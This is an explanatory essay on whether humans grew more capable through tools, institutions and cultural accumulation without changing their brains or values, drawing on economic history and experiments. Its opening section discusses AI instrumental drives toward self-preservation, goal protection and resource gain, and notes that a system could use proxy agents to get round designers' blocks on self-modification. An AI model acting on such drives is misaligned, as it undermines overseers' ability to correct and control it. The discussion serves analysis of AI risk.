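# Human capability growth through tools and institutions without changing human brains

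## What the human precedent is and why it matters for AI

Ten thousand years ago, nobody had invented writing or tamed the horse, so a person with news for someone a hundred kilometres away had to carry it on foot or by boat, or rely on another traveller to remember it. Today, a person can telephone someone on another continent with the news in seconds. People usually attribute the difference to what humans have built since then, such as writing, machines, firms and science, rather than to any improvement in the human brain.

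Some writers on artificial intelligence treat that history as a precedent. The human precedent is the claim that humans gained great power through amplification while their minds and values stayed the same. Amplification is a gain in capability that comes from things outside the mind, such as notation, machines, other people and rules for working together. Capability is what an agent can get done, alone or with tools and helpers. If the claim is true and carries over to AI, an AI agent could grow far more powerful without any change to whatever holds its goals. That would be good news if its goals were good, but an agent with bad goals could become dangerous without anyone building it a better mind.

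*Recursive Self-Improvement*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, credits human progress over about fifty thousand years to the knowledge and infrastructure that people inherit from earlier generations, and counts this as a type of self-improvement. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes modern humans, who can alter the planet's climate, as in a sense already "superintelligent" compared with humans before technology. Narayanan and Kapoor use this point to reassure readers that AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI, because human intelligence is special in its ability to use tools. Someone could just as well conclude from the same history that an AI agent with its own tools and helpers will become more capable in the way humans did.

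### Why an agent would seek capability and guard its goals

The precedent matters because of an older argument about what capable AI systems would do. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves and protect their utility functions unless their designers counteract these tendencies. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is.

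In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro (2009) explained why these tendencies make self-modification delicate. If a system makes its algorithms more efficient, or learns faster, it performs better for the rest of its existence. But a change that subtly shifts its goals lasts just as long, and the result could be very bad by the system's current goals. He concluded that such a system would study itself in detail and work out exactly what its goals were before it changed its own code.

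Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, framed the argument in terms of final and instrumental goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it serves some other goal. People have no drive to fill out tax returns, to take Bostrom's example, but they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with things they care about. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, because those goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He discussed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

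Goal preservation means keeping an agent's final goals, the things it ultimately aims at, the same while its capability grows. It covers only final goals, because any sensible agent revises its instrumental goals as it learns. An agent will usually do more for its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason now to avoid losing them.

Both authors allowed exceptions. An agent might delete part of its goals if storing that part uses more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. It might adopt a new goal, such as keeping its promises or punishing anyone who harms it, so that others can see the commitment and act on it. It might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming someone motivated by compassion. Bostrom added that humans often seem happy to let their values drift. For example, someone who decides to have a child may expect to value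 the child for its own sake later, even if they don't much like children at the time. This makes it harder to use humans as an example of an agent whose goals stayed the same.

The reason to seek more intelligence also has exceptions. Bostrom noted that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. His footnote on this point describes the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

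Capability and goal preservation come into conflict when the way to gain capability is to alter the mind, because the same operation can disturb the goals. A small calculation makes the trade plain. Let M be the value an agent expects, by its present goals, if it leaves itself alone. Let H be the value if it alters itself and its goals survive, L the value if it alters itself and its goals shift, and p the probability of a shift. Assume that H is larger than M and M larger than L. The alteration is worth making only if

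(1 − p)H + pL > M, which is the same as p < (H − M)/(H − L).

With M = 100, H = 150 and L = 0, the agent should accept any risk of a shift below one in three. But an agent with changed goals may work against its old ones, like the book-loving agent Omohundro imagined that ends up wanting to burn books. If L is −400, the tolerable risk falls to one in eleven. A more capable altered agent can also burn more books, so a larger gain in capability can bring a larger possible loss.

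Getting p close to zero is a hard design problem. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* describes the task as building an agent that pursues some goal, is willing to modify itself, and with very high probability pursues the same goal afterwards. The main difficulty it names is a logical one, that an agent cannot formally trust its own reasoning by believing that whatever it believes is true. This makes it hard for the agent to vouch for a successor, a new or modified agent that takes over its work, when the successor will reason in much the same way. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, even argued that an AI would have reason to fear its own improved version.

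Amplification seems to let an agent become more capable while keeping p near zero, because acquiring a better instrument, a library or a staff does not modify its mind or goals. Bostrom's list allows for this, since it treats technology and resources separately from cognitive enhancement. Omohundro considered a similar route when he asked what would happen if designers gave a system a revulsion against changing its own code. He answered that the system might build proxy agents to do the computations it could not do itself, or put a new layer of software on top of the old one and change only that. He meant this as a reason why designers could not hope to block self-improvement, but it also describes how an agent could get stronger with its core untouched. However, a proxy agent with goals of its own would bring the original problem back.

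Engineers already build AI systems partly along these lines. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and programmers can change the code, prompts and tools around the model without changing those weights. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) argued that coding agents can now make such changes to themselves, for example by finding new prompting schemes or tools that no human designed. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which an agent edits its own code, tests variants and keeps the changes that perform better. If the test stays fixed, progress slows or stalls once the agent has learned everything the test can measure.

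### Engelbart's framework

The clearest early statement that capability belongs to a whole system, and not to the person inside it, is about people. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart, in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, asked how individuals come to be as effective as they are. He pictured someone with all our basic sensory, mental and motor capabilities but without our background of knowledge and procedure. Such a person could not drive a car through traffic, request a book from the library or call anyone on the telephone. Engelbart gave the name "augmentation means" to whatever makes up the difference, and sorted them into four classes:

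- Artifacts are physical objects for human comfort, for handling materials and for handling symbols.
- Language is the way a person divides the world into concepts, together with the symbols that stand for them.
- Methodology is the set of methods, procedures and strategies that a person brings to solving problems.
- Training is what brings a person's skill with the other three to the point where they work.

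He called the combination of a human with these four things an H-LAM/T system, after their initials.

The system's power comes from how it divides work. Engelbart wrote that the human mind neither learns nor acts by large leaps, and the means of augmentation break a large problem into steps small enough for a person to take. Writing a memo, for instance, involves planning, developing the subject matter, composing text, producing a copy and distributing it. A writer can do the first three mentally for a short memo, but a long one needs paper and several drafts, so nearly every step depends on both the person and the artifacts. Somebody also has to decide which step comes next, and Engelbart held that methodology resides in this "executive capability".

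On this view, a tool does more than save effort directly. Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a stylus that could copy passages from old drafts. At first it would only save some typing. But a writer who can rearrange text easily can draft more loosely, then start keeping special files of material, then take on procedures that were too cumbersome before. The change spreads to both the simpler and the more complex parts of the person's work. Engelbart also tried the reverse, tying a pencil to a brick to see how a worse tool would affect writing. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) counted several things as increased capability: quicker or better comprehension, quicker or better solutions, and solutions to problems the person could not solve before.

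Engelbart said explicitly that none of this required a better brain. He first rejected the phrase "intelligence amplifier", which he traced to W. Ross Ashby, but then accepted it as long as it didn't imply an attempt to raise native human intelligence. The amplified intelligence belongs to the H-LAM/T system as a whole. In his account of how thought developed, people learned to use mental symbols, and then marks on sand and paper, while remaining at the same stage of biological evolution.

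Even so, Engelbart's account supports the human precedent less than it first appears to, because the person in his system also changes. The system includes training, which works on the person. He assumed that learning organises something in the brain, and he held that the key decision in a complex problem comes from the state of the person's "mental structure" at that moment. He also hypothesised that the means people use to handle symbols outside the head affect both their language and their capacity for intellectual work.

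If capability belongs to the whole system, checking that each person's goals stay the same is not enough, because a firm or a ministry can act on purposes that none of its members holds. Engelbart's framework does not address this possibility. It takes the human's goals as given and focuses on how the system can serve them better.

### Five premises and three senses of "unchanged"

Written out as an argument, the human precedent needs five premises:

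1. Human capability grew greatly.
2. Tools and institutions caused the growth.
3. Human minds did not change.
4. Human values did not change.
5. The lesson carries over to AI.

The words "did not change" are ambiguous because they could refer to the inherited brain, the developed brain or values. The inherited brain is the brain as far as genes specify it, before learning. The developed brain is the adult brain as upbringing, schooling and practice have shaped it. Values, in the sense that matters for goal preservation, are the final goals that people pursue. If a baby born ten thousand years ago could grow up in a modern city, it would keep its inherited brain but form a developed brain, and perhaps values, that its parents never had.

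A brain's outward appearance is weak evidence of what it can do. Bostrom remarked that the brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill would look almost the same side by side, but added in a footnote that differences that look small can have profound effects on how a brain functions.

The inherited brain can stay the same while the developed brain changes, and the argument depends on which one is meant. If schooling and tools remade the developed brain, then humans did alter their minds as they gained power, through learning rather than surgery or breeding. If their values held steady through that change, the precedent could survive, but as evidence that an agent can alter its mind and keep its goals, which is a different lesson from the one usually drawn. If their values changed, the case would count against the precedent, because it would show that goals can shift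 with no change to the underlying design. The same distinction matters for AI because training sets a model's weights, so they resemble the developed brain at least as much as the inherited one.

Each premise needs different evidence. Historical records are evidence of how much capability grew, but they are weaker evidence of what caused the growth, because population, health and schooling changed alongside tools. Experiments can separate these causes better by comparing how people do the same task with and without a tool, or alone and in an organised group.

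Researchers study the inherited brain using ancient DNA and skulls, and the developed brain using scans of people who can and cannot read and studies of schooling. Some of this research uses natural experiments, which compare similar people whom an outside event, such as a new law, affected differently.

Values are harder to study because nobody can survey people who lived ten thousand years ago. Researchers instead compare living societies with different institutions, and track changes in what people value over the much shorter periods for which they have data. The histories of charities, companies and other institutions also show whether an organisation that multiplies what its founders can do continues to serve their purpose, and whether legal or financial arrangements can keep it doing so.

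Engelbart observed that a person's entire effect on the world passes through limited motor channels. Researchers can measure that flow as throughput, the rate in bits per second at which a person's choices carry information into the world. A low rate would cap what tools can do for a human who has to make every choice, but an AI system might have no such cap. AI developers also have more ways to increase capability. People ten thousand years ago could not redesign their brains, so they could only build tools and institutions. Developers can give a model better tools, but they can also retrain it or replace it with a successor.

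## Historical records of how much human capability has grown

The argument from human precedent depends on human capability having grown greatly. Economists have measured that growth by estimating how much work it took in each period to get a few things that people always wanted. The best-known example is artificial light. In a 1996 paper, the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated how long a person had to work to buy 1,000 lumen-hours of light, about what a 60-watt bulb gives in 70 minutes.

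For each period, Nordhaus needed the price of a fuel, the light it gives and the hourly wage. Dividing the price of enough fuel for 1,000 lumen-hours by the wage gives the hours of work needed to buy that much light. There were no price records or laboratory tests for the oldest light sources, so he ran the tests himself. BBC News' *Why the falling cost of light matters* recounts that he burned 9 kg of wood while recording the firelight with a light meter, then did the same with a Roman lamp full of sesame oil.

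HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* collects his estimates, which start at 58 hours of work in the Paleolithic, most of it spent gathering wood. The figure fell to about 5.4 hours in 1800, 0.22 hours in 1900 and 0.00012 hours (less than half a second) in 1992. The work needed for the same amount of light therefore fell about elevenfold between the Paleolithic and 1800, and about 45,000-fold between 1800 and 1992.

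Better lamps account for only part of this fall. Based on efficiencies listed by HumanProgress, a compact fluorescent bulb of 1992 gave nearly 700 times as much light per watt as a candle made from whale wax. The rest of the fall came from cheaper energy and higher wages, and wages rose because of changes across the economy. A separate British series by Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson, reproduced in Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, leaves wages out. In that series, a kilowatt-hour gave 30 lumen-hours of light in 1700 and 25,000 in 2000, about 830 times as much.

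### The cost of computation

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) measures the computing power of 253 devices, from early calculators to the computers of 2006. Its unit is a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80.

| Period | Typical computing power (by hand = 1) | Hours of work to buy a million units of computation |
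|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1 | 278 |
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | 53 |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | 31 |
| 1940–1949 | 1,670 | 3.2 |
| 1960–1969 | 2.9 million | 0.0027 |
| 1980–1989 | 150 million | 0.000033 |
| 2000–2006 | 840 billion | 0.000000000008 |

These are medians for each period. Over the whole span from 1850 to 2006, Nordhaus estimated that the labour cost of computation fell by a factor of 73 trillion, or about 20 per cent a year. Until the 1940s, progress was only around 3 per cent a year, which he thought was probably close to the average for the whole economy. His statistical test placed the break in the trend at 1944, although the data were not enough to clearly distinguish that year from nearby years.

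No single task can test both a mechanical adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus chained several tests into one index. He used addition speed for the oldest machines, formulas that combine speed with memory for the early computers, and standard suites of programs for recent ones. Because errors can build up across the chain, he checked the index by having a 1.7 GHz personal computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as manual calculation on this test and 410 billion times as fast on the chained index, which is close enough to rule out a serious accumulated error. The figures from before 1945 are less reliable, and estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three.

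The index probably understates the gain, because it covers only tasks the machines of each period could do. A clerk in 1850, for example, could not have run a weather simulation at any price. The index also leaves out the costs and benefits of software and networks, and none of the modern test suites weights its tasks by economic importance.

### Output per person and the problem of new goods

Light and computation are narrow tasks at which tools did unusually well. The broadest long series come from the Maddison Project, which continues the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison. Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison Project Database 2023* (2024) covers 169 countries up to 2022.

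Estimates of economic output for recent decades can draw on official national accounts. For earlier periods, economic historians reconstruct each country's output from surviving records, and the resulting growth series go back as far as 1252 for England and 1348 for Holland. To compare countries, researchers also need a benchmark, a year in which they know how much each country's money could buy. They start from income in that year and work backwards along the growth series, so the choice of benchmark can raise or lower a country's entire income history relative to its neighbours'. Bolt and van Zanden (2024), in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, tested three approaches. They kept Maddison's 1990 benchmark as the base, and added a 2011 benchmark for recent decades and a comparison of Britain and the United States in 1909.

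The oldest GDP estimates rest on little evidence. Our World in Data's *Gross domestic product (GDP)* (2024) lists a single article about the economy of the Roman Empire as the source for its estimates for the year 1 in places as far apart as Portugal and Iraq.

The database expresses incomes in international dollars, a hypothetical currency meant to buy the same quantity and quality of goods anywhere and at any time. That works for wheat, but no sum of money could buy penicillin in 1820. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, illustrated the problem with a choice between spending a thousand dollars from the 1893 Sears mail-order catalogue at 1893 prices and spending it from the 1993 catalogue at 1993 prices. Official indexes put prices in 1993 at more than ten times their 1893 level, so the money should buy far more from the old catalogue. But the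 old catalogue has no video recorders, and Bresnahan and Gordon guessed that most people would put the real rise in the cost of living at three, five or seven times. If that guess is right, official figures understate how much better off people became.

Estimates of the gain from a new good can also be too high. Someone who lives in a suburb today would be badly off without a car, but their great-grandparents could walk to the shops and meet their neighbours on the way. If we value the car by what a modern driver would lose without it, we credit it with meeting a need that it helped to create. Bresnahan and Gordon concluded that assuming fixed tastes over decades or centuries is "surely an analytical error". This complicates the human precedent. To add up the gain in capability over two centuries, economists need a stable measure of what people want, and the precedent's claim that values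 stayed unchanged relies on a similar stability. A new taste for cars may still be only a new instrumental goal, a different way to get the mobility and company that people always wanted, but we cannot tell from price data whether it is.

### More people or more output per person

Total output equals the number of people times output per person. If Y is output, P is population and y is output per person, then Y = P × y. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so growth between two dates splits cleanly in two:

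ln(Y₂/Y₁) = ln(P₂/P₁) + ln(y₂/y₁)

According to the Maddison series, the world had about 1.04 billion people in 1820, with an average income of about 1,100 international dollars at 2011 prices. By 2022 it had about 7.9 billion people with an average income of about 16,700 dollars. Population grew about 7.6 times, output per person 15 times and total output 115 times. The natural logarithms of the first two ratios are 2.03 and 2.72, which add up to 4.75, so population growth accounts for 2.03/4.75, or about 43 per cent, of the growth in total output. Average income in 1820 is uncertain, but any value between 1,000 and 1,300 dollars gives a share between 42 and 44 per cent.

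Before 1820, by contrast, most growth in total output came from population growth. In Angus Maddison's own older estimates, population grew from about 226 million in the year 1 to 1.04 billion in 1820, while income per person rose from 467 to 666 in 1990 dollars. By the same method, population growth accounts for about 81 per cent of the growth in output. The income figures that far back are close to guesswork, but they would have to be wrong by a wide margin to overturn this result.

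More than two-fifths of the growth since 1820 accompanied an increase in the number of people, so amplification of the individual doesn't account for everything humanity can do now. The counterpart of population growth for an AI system would be running more copies, rather than giving one copy better tools.

However, this split treats the two parts as independent, and they may not be. A larger population has less land per person, which lowers output per person, but it also has more people who might invent something everyone else can use.

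### Kremer's model

Michael Kremer built a model on that second possibility in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). It has three assumptions. The first is that output depends on technology A and population P, with a fixed amount of land:

Y = A·Pᵃ, where a is between 0 and 1

Because a is below 1, each extra person adds less than the one before, and output per person is y = A·Pᵃ⁻¹. The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. Whenever income rises above a subsistence level, which we can call m, population grows until income falls back to it. Setting y equal to m gives the population that a given technology can support:

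P = (A/m)^(1/(1−a))

The third assumption is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to population:

growth rate of A = g·P

where g stands for the inventiveness of one person. By the second equation, population grows 1/(1−a) times as fast as technology, so

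growth rate of P = (g/(1−a))·P

Here the growth rate rises with population instead of staying constant as it does in exponential growth. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before, and if this pattern held exactly, population would become infinite at a finite date.

Kremer compared this with estimates of world population going back a million years and found that the population growth rate did rise roughly in proportion to population for most of that time. The pattern stopped in the second half of the twentieth century, when growth slowed although there were more people than ever. Kremer allowed for this with a version of the model in which people have fewer children once they are rich enough.

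He also had a neater test, which compared groups of people that rising seas separated when the ice sheets melted about twelve thousand years ago. Until then, the groups could exchange techniques. If more people produce more ideas, technology should have advanced faster in the larger regions after the separation. By about 1500, the combined landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. On tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, the population had died out.

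The ordering is striking, but there are only five cases, and larger landmasses also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could also explain it. The population estimates are also weak. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the figures for early periods are too unreliable to show steady acceleration, and that a few separate jumps fit the record about as well.

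If Kremer is even roughly right, his model supports the human precedent, because technology takes off while g stays constant and no one is any cleverer than their ancestors. But it also weakens the precedent, because the growth comes from a population of inventors who share what they find. That is little evidence of how far a single mind could get with better tools.

### Falling research productivity

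The simplest version of Kremer's model assumes that ideas do not get harder to find. Nordhaus had suggested otherwise in 1982 with what he called the depletion hypothesis. As Bresnahan and Gordon summarise it, the world was running out of new ideas much as Texas had run out of oil.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Their starting point is an identity:

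growth rate of A = research productivity × number of researchers

The number of "effective" researchers is research spending divided by the wage of highly educated workers, so a pay rise does not look like extra effort. If growth stays constant while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must have fallen.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", by Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, gives computer chips as its best example of falling research productivity. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a steady growth rate of about 35 per cent a year. By 2014, keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 18, or about 6.8 per cent a year. For the United States economy as a whole, the number of effective researchers has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s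 while growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of about 41. The paper also finds that research productivity has declined in work on crop yields and medicine.

To compare fields, they let research productivity fall as the field advances:

growth rate of A = c·S·A^(−β)

where S is the number of researchers, c is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When A doubles, a field needs 2^β times as many researchers to keep growing at the same rate. Their estimate of β for chips is only about 0.2, so each doubling of chip density called for about 15 per cent more researchers. For the whole economy it is about 3.1, which means that each doubling of productivity called for more than eight times as many. Chips became the famous example because the fall is so easy to see, but by this measure they are the field where research held up best.

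These results depend on measuring progress as percentage growth, as Bloom and his co-authors do. A researcher in 2014 contributed much less to the percentage growth of chip density than one in 1971, but added far more transistors. Percentage growth is the right unit for explaining why living standards rise at a steady rate, but it is less clearly right for judging whether tools made an individual researcher more capable. Chip density also misses part of the gain in performance. Nordhaus found that between 1982 and 2001, computing power grew 18 per cent a year faster than Moore's law for chip density would imply.

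*Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), by Teresa Fort, Nathan Goldschlag and colleagues, challenges this view more directly. It links patents to American firms over 46 years to separate how productively researchers generate ideas from how much growth those ideas generate. Patents per researcher rose, there was little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents, and the link between patents and firms' growth stayed fairly stable. The decline was in growth unrelated to patents. If so, Bloom and his colleagues may have blamed research for a slowdown that began elsewhere. But patents vary in how much knowledge they represent, and firms may have learned to get more patents out of the same work. The calculated fall in aggregate research productivity looks sound to me, but its cause is still disputed.

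### Why the series do not identify the cause

Since the nineteenth century, the labour cost of computation has fallen by about 20 per cent a year and that of light by about 6 per cent, while world output per person has risen by little more than 1 per cent a year. Output has grown more slowly partly because a tool speeds up only some of what a person does. The calculator maker Burroughs reported in 1909 that its machine let a clerk add columns of figures six times as fast. A clerk who spent half the day adding and half dealing with customers would get about 1.7 times as much done with the machine, and even an infinitely fast one could only double the total.

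The break in the computing trend around 1944 came within a single generation, far too fast for a change in inherited brains to explain it, though the timing of genetic change over longer periods needs separate evidence. Nordhaus's index measures the machines directly, so there is little doubt that better machines made computation cheaper.

The link from these gains to output per person is much less secure, because schooling, health, trade and energy use grew alongside tools. Causation can also run the other way, because rich societies can afford more machines and researchers. Cheaper computing also did not reliably bring faster growth. *Progress of computing* (2023), a working paper from Cambridge's Bennett School, cites estimates that labour productivity growth in Britain's information and communication sector more than halved between 1998–2007 and 2008–2019.

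Even with perfect data, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit. Bresnahan and Gordon pointed out that the value of a car depends on roads, petrol stations and drivers who know how to use it. If a car without roads is worth 1, roads without cars are worth 1, and the two together are worth 10, the remaining 8 can't be credited to either alone.

Training complicates the accounts in the same way. In Tokyo in 1946, a champion abacus user raced the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan. The abacus user finished the addition problems in an average of 75 seconds, against 120 for the calculator operator. Nordhaus worked out that the abacus made the champion about four and a half times as fast as someone calculating by hand. For people who had passed only the lowest grade of the Japanese licensing exam, he put the advantage at about 10 per cent. They used the same tool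 as the champion, and most of the difference came from practice.

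## Experiments on what tools and organisation add

The two contestants in the Tokyo race differed in practice and talent as well as in their tools. We can learn more about what a tool adds by giving the same person a better or worse one. Engelbart did this by tying a pencil to a brick and timing the results. Writing a seven-word sentence took 7 seconds on a typewriter, 20 seconds with an ordinary pencil and 65 seconds with the brick. Larger handwriting cut the brick time to 42 seconds.

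A person took nine times as long to write with the brick as with the typewriter. The demonstration used a single sentence and measured how fast someone can put down words they already have. Engelbart also suggested that if people had only the brick to write with, fewer would attempt long calculations or careful written arguments, and commerce and government would have developed differently. That seems likely, but the timings don't test it.

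### Paper and working memory

Writing also lets people solve problems that they could hardly solve without it. Take 386 × 274. The usual method splits it into three easier products and adds them:

386 × 4 = 1,544
386 × 70 = 27,020
386 × 200 = 77,200
Total = 105,764

Someone who does this in their head has to remember every number they will need again. When they reach the third product, they are holding 386, the remaining 2 and a running total of 28,564. They have to remember these nine digits while they work out 77,200 and add it on. This is too much for most people's working memory, the small store that holds information while we use it. A typical adult can repeat back only about seven random digits, even with nothing else to do.

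In written multiplication, no step involves more than two digits and a carry. The hardest step in the second product is 8 × 7 + 4 = 60. The writer then puts down the 0, carries the 6 and can forget everything else. Working memory is no larger than before, but the paper holds the intermediate results.

The notation helps too. In our numerals, a digit's place shows whether it counts ones, tens or hundreds, so a table of one-digit products is enough to multiply numbers of any length. Roman numerals offer no such short procedure, even though paper stores CCCLXXXVI and CCLXXIV just as well. A better method can even replace the paper. To multiply 386 by 274, a good mental calculator can use the fact that 274 is one less than 275, which is a quarter of 1,100. They can then take a quarter of 424,600 (386 times 1,100) and subtract 386. But people have to learn the table, the procedure and the shortcut,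 so paper only helps someone whose developed brain already contains part of the method.

### A wheel that improved without better understanding

Long multiplication is an example of cumulative culture, knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. Researchers study cumulative culture in the laboratory by treating each participant as a generation and passing that person's work to the next participant.

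In 2019, Maxime Derex and three colleagues had French students try to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide to 12 positions, which allowed 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements. A wheel speeds up more easily if its weights are close to the axle, but it gets a better start if its centre of mass is above and slightly ahead of the axle. The best wheels compromise between the two, because shifting the centre of mass means moving some weight outwards.

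The students worked in chains of five, and each had five attempts. Before starting, each student after the first saw the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. After building, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

Over 14 chains, the average wheel speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth. The best possible wheel reached about 154. The average score on the prediction test was 4.60 out of ten for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth.

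The fifth students apparently understood wheels no better than the first, but they inherited two good designs and kept any change that made the wheel faster. Part of the capability was therefore in the wheel and in the tradition of passing it on. This supports the human precedent, because a person can get more done by joining a longer tradition without becoming cleverer. It also means people can depend on a technique none of them can explain, and may not know what to adjust if conditions change.

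In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of what made the wheel fast. This made no clear difference to how quickly the wheels improved. Most theories covered only one of the two properties or neither, and students who inherited a theory about one property tried a narrower range of wheels. They then understood that property better and the other one worse.

The finding about understanding is less secure than the finding about speed. *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, which reports a partial replication, reached the opposite conclusion, that understanding rose as the wheels improved. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, a post by the same researchers, explains that they used longer tests of understanding and added a control group that never worked with the wheel.

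The original result doesn't rule this out, because its 95 per cent interval for the change in score ran from −0.34 to 0.25 points per generation. Over four handovers, that is compatible with a gain of about one question in ten. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin, a researcher outside the project, said that learners "do not tinker at random" and noted that the students avoided arrangements that made the wheel worse in both respects. The experiment is good evidence that improvement doesn't require full understanding, but not that reasoning is unnecessary.

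### How group size helps keep a technique alive

A chain with one person per generation loses a technique as soon as one person fails to learn it. In a 2013 experiment, Derex and colleagues tested whether larger groups are less likely to lose techniques. Players in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 watched demonstrations of how to make a simple virtual arrowhead and a complex virtual fishing net. They then made their own and could learn from each other. Derex and Mesoudi report in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures* that tools in larger groups were less likely to get worse and more likely to improve, and that larger groups were more likely to keep both kinds.

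There is a simple reason why a larger group might keep the net. If each player independently has a probability q of making nets, the probability that at least one of n players does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, estimated that a single player would have an 80 per cent chance of making only arrowheads by the end, so q is 0.2. The formula then comes close to the results:

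| Group size | Groups that still made nets | Observed share | Share the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 15 | 47% | 36% |
| 4 | 7 of 12 | 58% | 59% |
| 8 | 10 of 12 | 83% | 83% |
| 16 | 11 of 12 | 92% | 97% |

The larger groups could have kept the net because they had more people who might make it, without any individual doing better. Andersson and Read (2014) argued from the same data, in *Group size and cultural complexity*, that larger groups performed worse. Derex replied that their method wrongly treated players as independent of their group. In his own analysis, individuals in larger groups were somewhat more likely to make nets, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.11). The experiment is therefore good evidence about what a group can retain, but weak evidence that a larger group makes each member more capable.

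Other experiments suggest that individuals can do better when they learn from several people. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi (2014) gave participants either one or three half-finished jigsaw puzzles from the previous generation. The number of pieces solved rose over time only among those who saw three, probably because they could combine the parts different people had solved.

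But more teachers do not always help. In an experiment with paper aeroplanes, flight distances improved over generations when each participant learned from one earlier participant, but not when each learned from two or four. Derex and Mesoudi attribute this to the design, which made participants spend a minute and a half on each teacher instead of letting them choose whom to copy. They also describe an experiment in which fully connected groups innovated more slowly than partly connected ones, because their members converged on similar solutions and had fewer different ideas to combine.

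The benefit of working in a group also depends on how complex the task is. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) compared groups with people working alone. On complex tasks, groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one, but they had no such advantage on simple tasks.

### The dispute over Tasmania and Oceania

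If larger groups keep more techniques, a population that becomes small or isolated might lose some. Joseph Henrich argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that this happened in Tasmania. The archaeological record suggests that Tasmanians gave up bone tools and warm clothing after rising seas cut them off. If Henrich is right, human capability can fall as well as rise without any change in the brain.

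His model has N learners in each generation, who all try to copy the most skilled person in the generation before. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α. Copies also vary because of luck and experiment, and β measures how much. With the particular bell-like curve that Henrich used for this variation, the skill of the best person changes in each generation by, on average,

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

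The first term is the loss from imperfect copying, and the second is the gain from having N chances that someone will do unusually well. Skill grows only if

N > e^(α/β − 0.577)

The threshold is about 83 people for a skill with α/β = 5 and about 1,700 for a harder skill with α/β = 8. A population of 1,000 would keep improving at the first skill while gradually losing the second.

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd looked for this pattern in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010) by comparing the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten island societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 types of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Between these extremes, the number of types rose by about 24 per cent with each doubling of population. But the fit is loose. Yap had 43 types with fewer than 5,000 people, and the Trobriand Islands had only 19 with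 about 8,000.

Studies elsewhere give mixed results. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more types of tools and more complex ones. This held after they allowed for the risk of food shortages, which can also lead people to make more specialised tools. But an earlier comparison of 34 hunter-gatherer societies, which are more like the Tasmanians, found no such relationship.

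Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and two co-authors criticised the theory in 2016. They argued that Henrich's model and a later one built on it link population size to culture only under implausible conditions, and that the models' predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence. One problem is the assumption that learners can find and copy the most skilled person in the whole population, when children in many small societies learn much of what they know from their parents. It is also hard to tell whether people lost a skill or stopped making a tool because they no longer needed it.

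Derex and Mesoudi answer that population still has an effect in later models when learners can copy only a few acquaintances. They add that the relevant number is how many people share information, which may be far more than live in one place. A hunter-gatherer band, for example, can learn from neighbours it meets regularly. This is a fair defence, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because archaeologists can rarely measure such contacts thousands of years later.

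The safest conclusion from this dispute is that population can limit how much technique a society maintains, while need and environment influence how close it comes to that limit. The Tasmanian case is weak evidence on its own.

### Management in Indian textile plants

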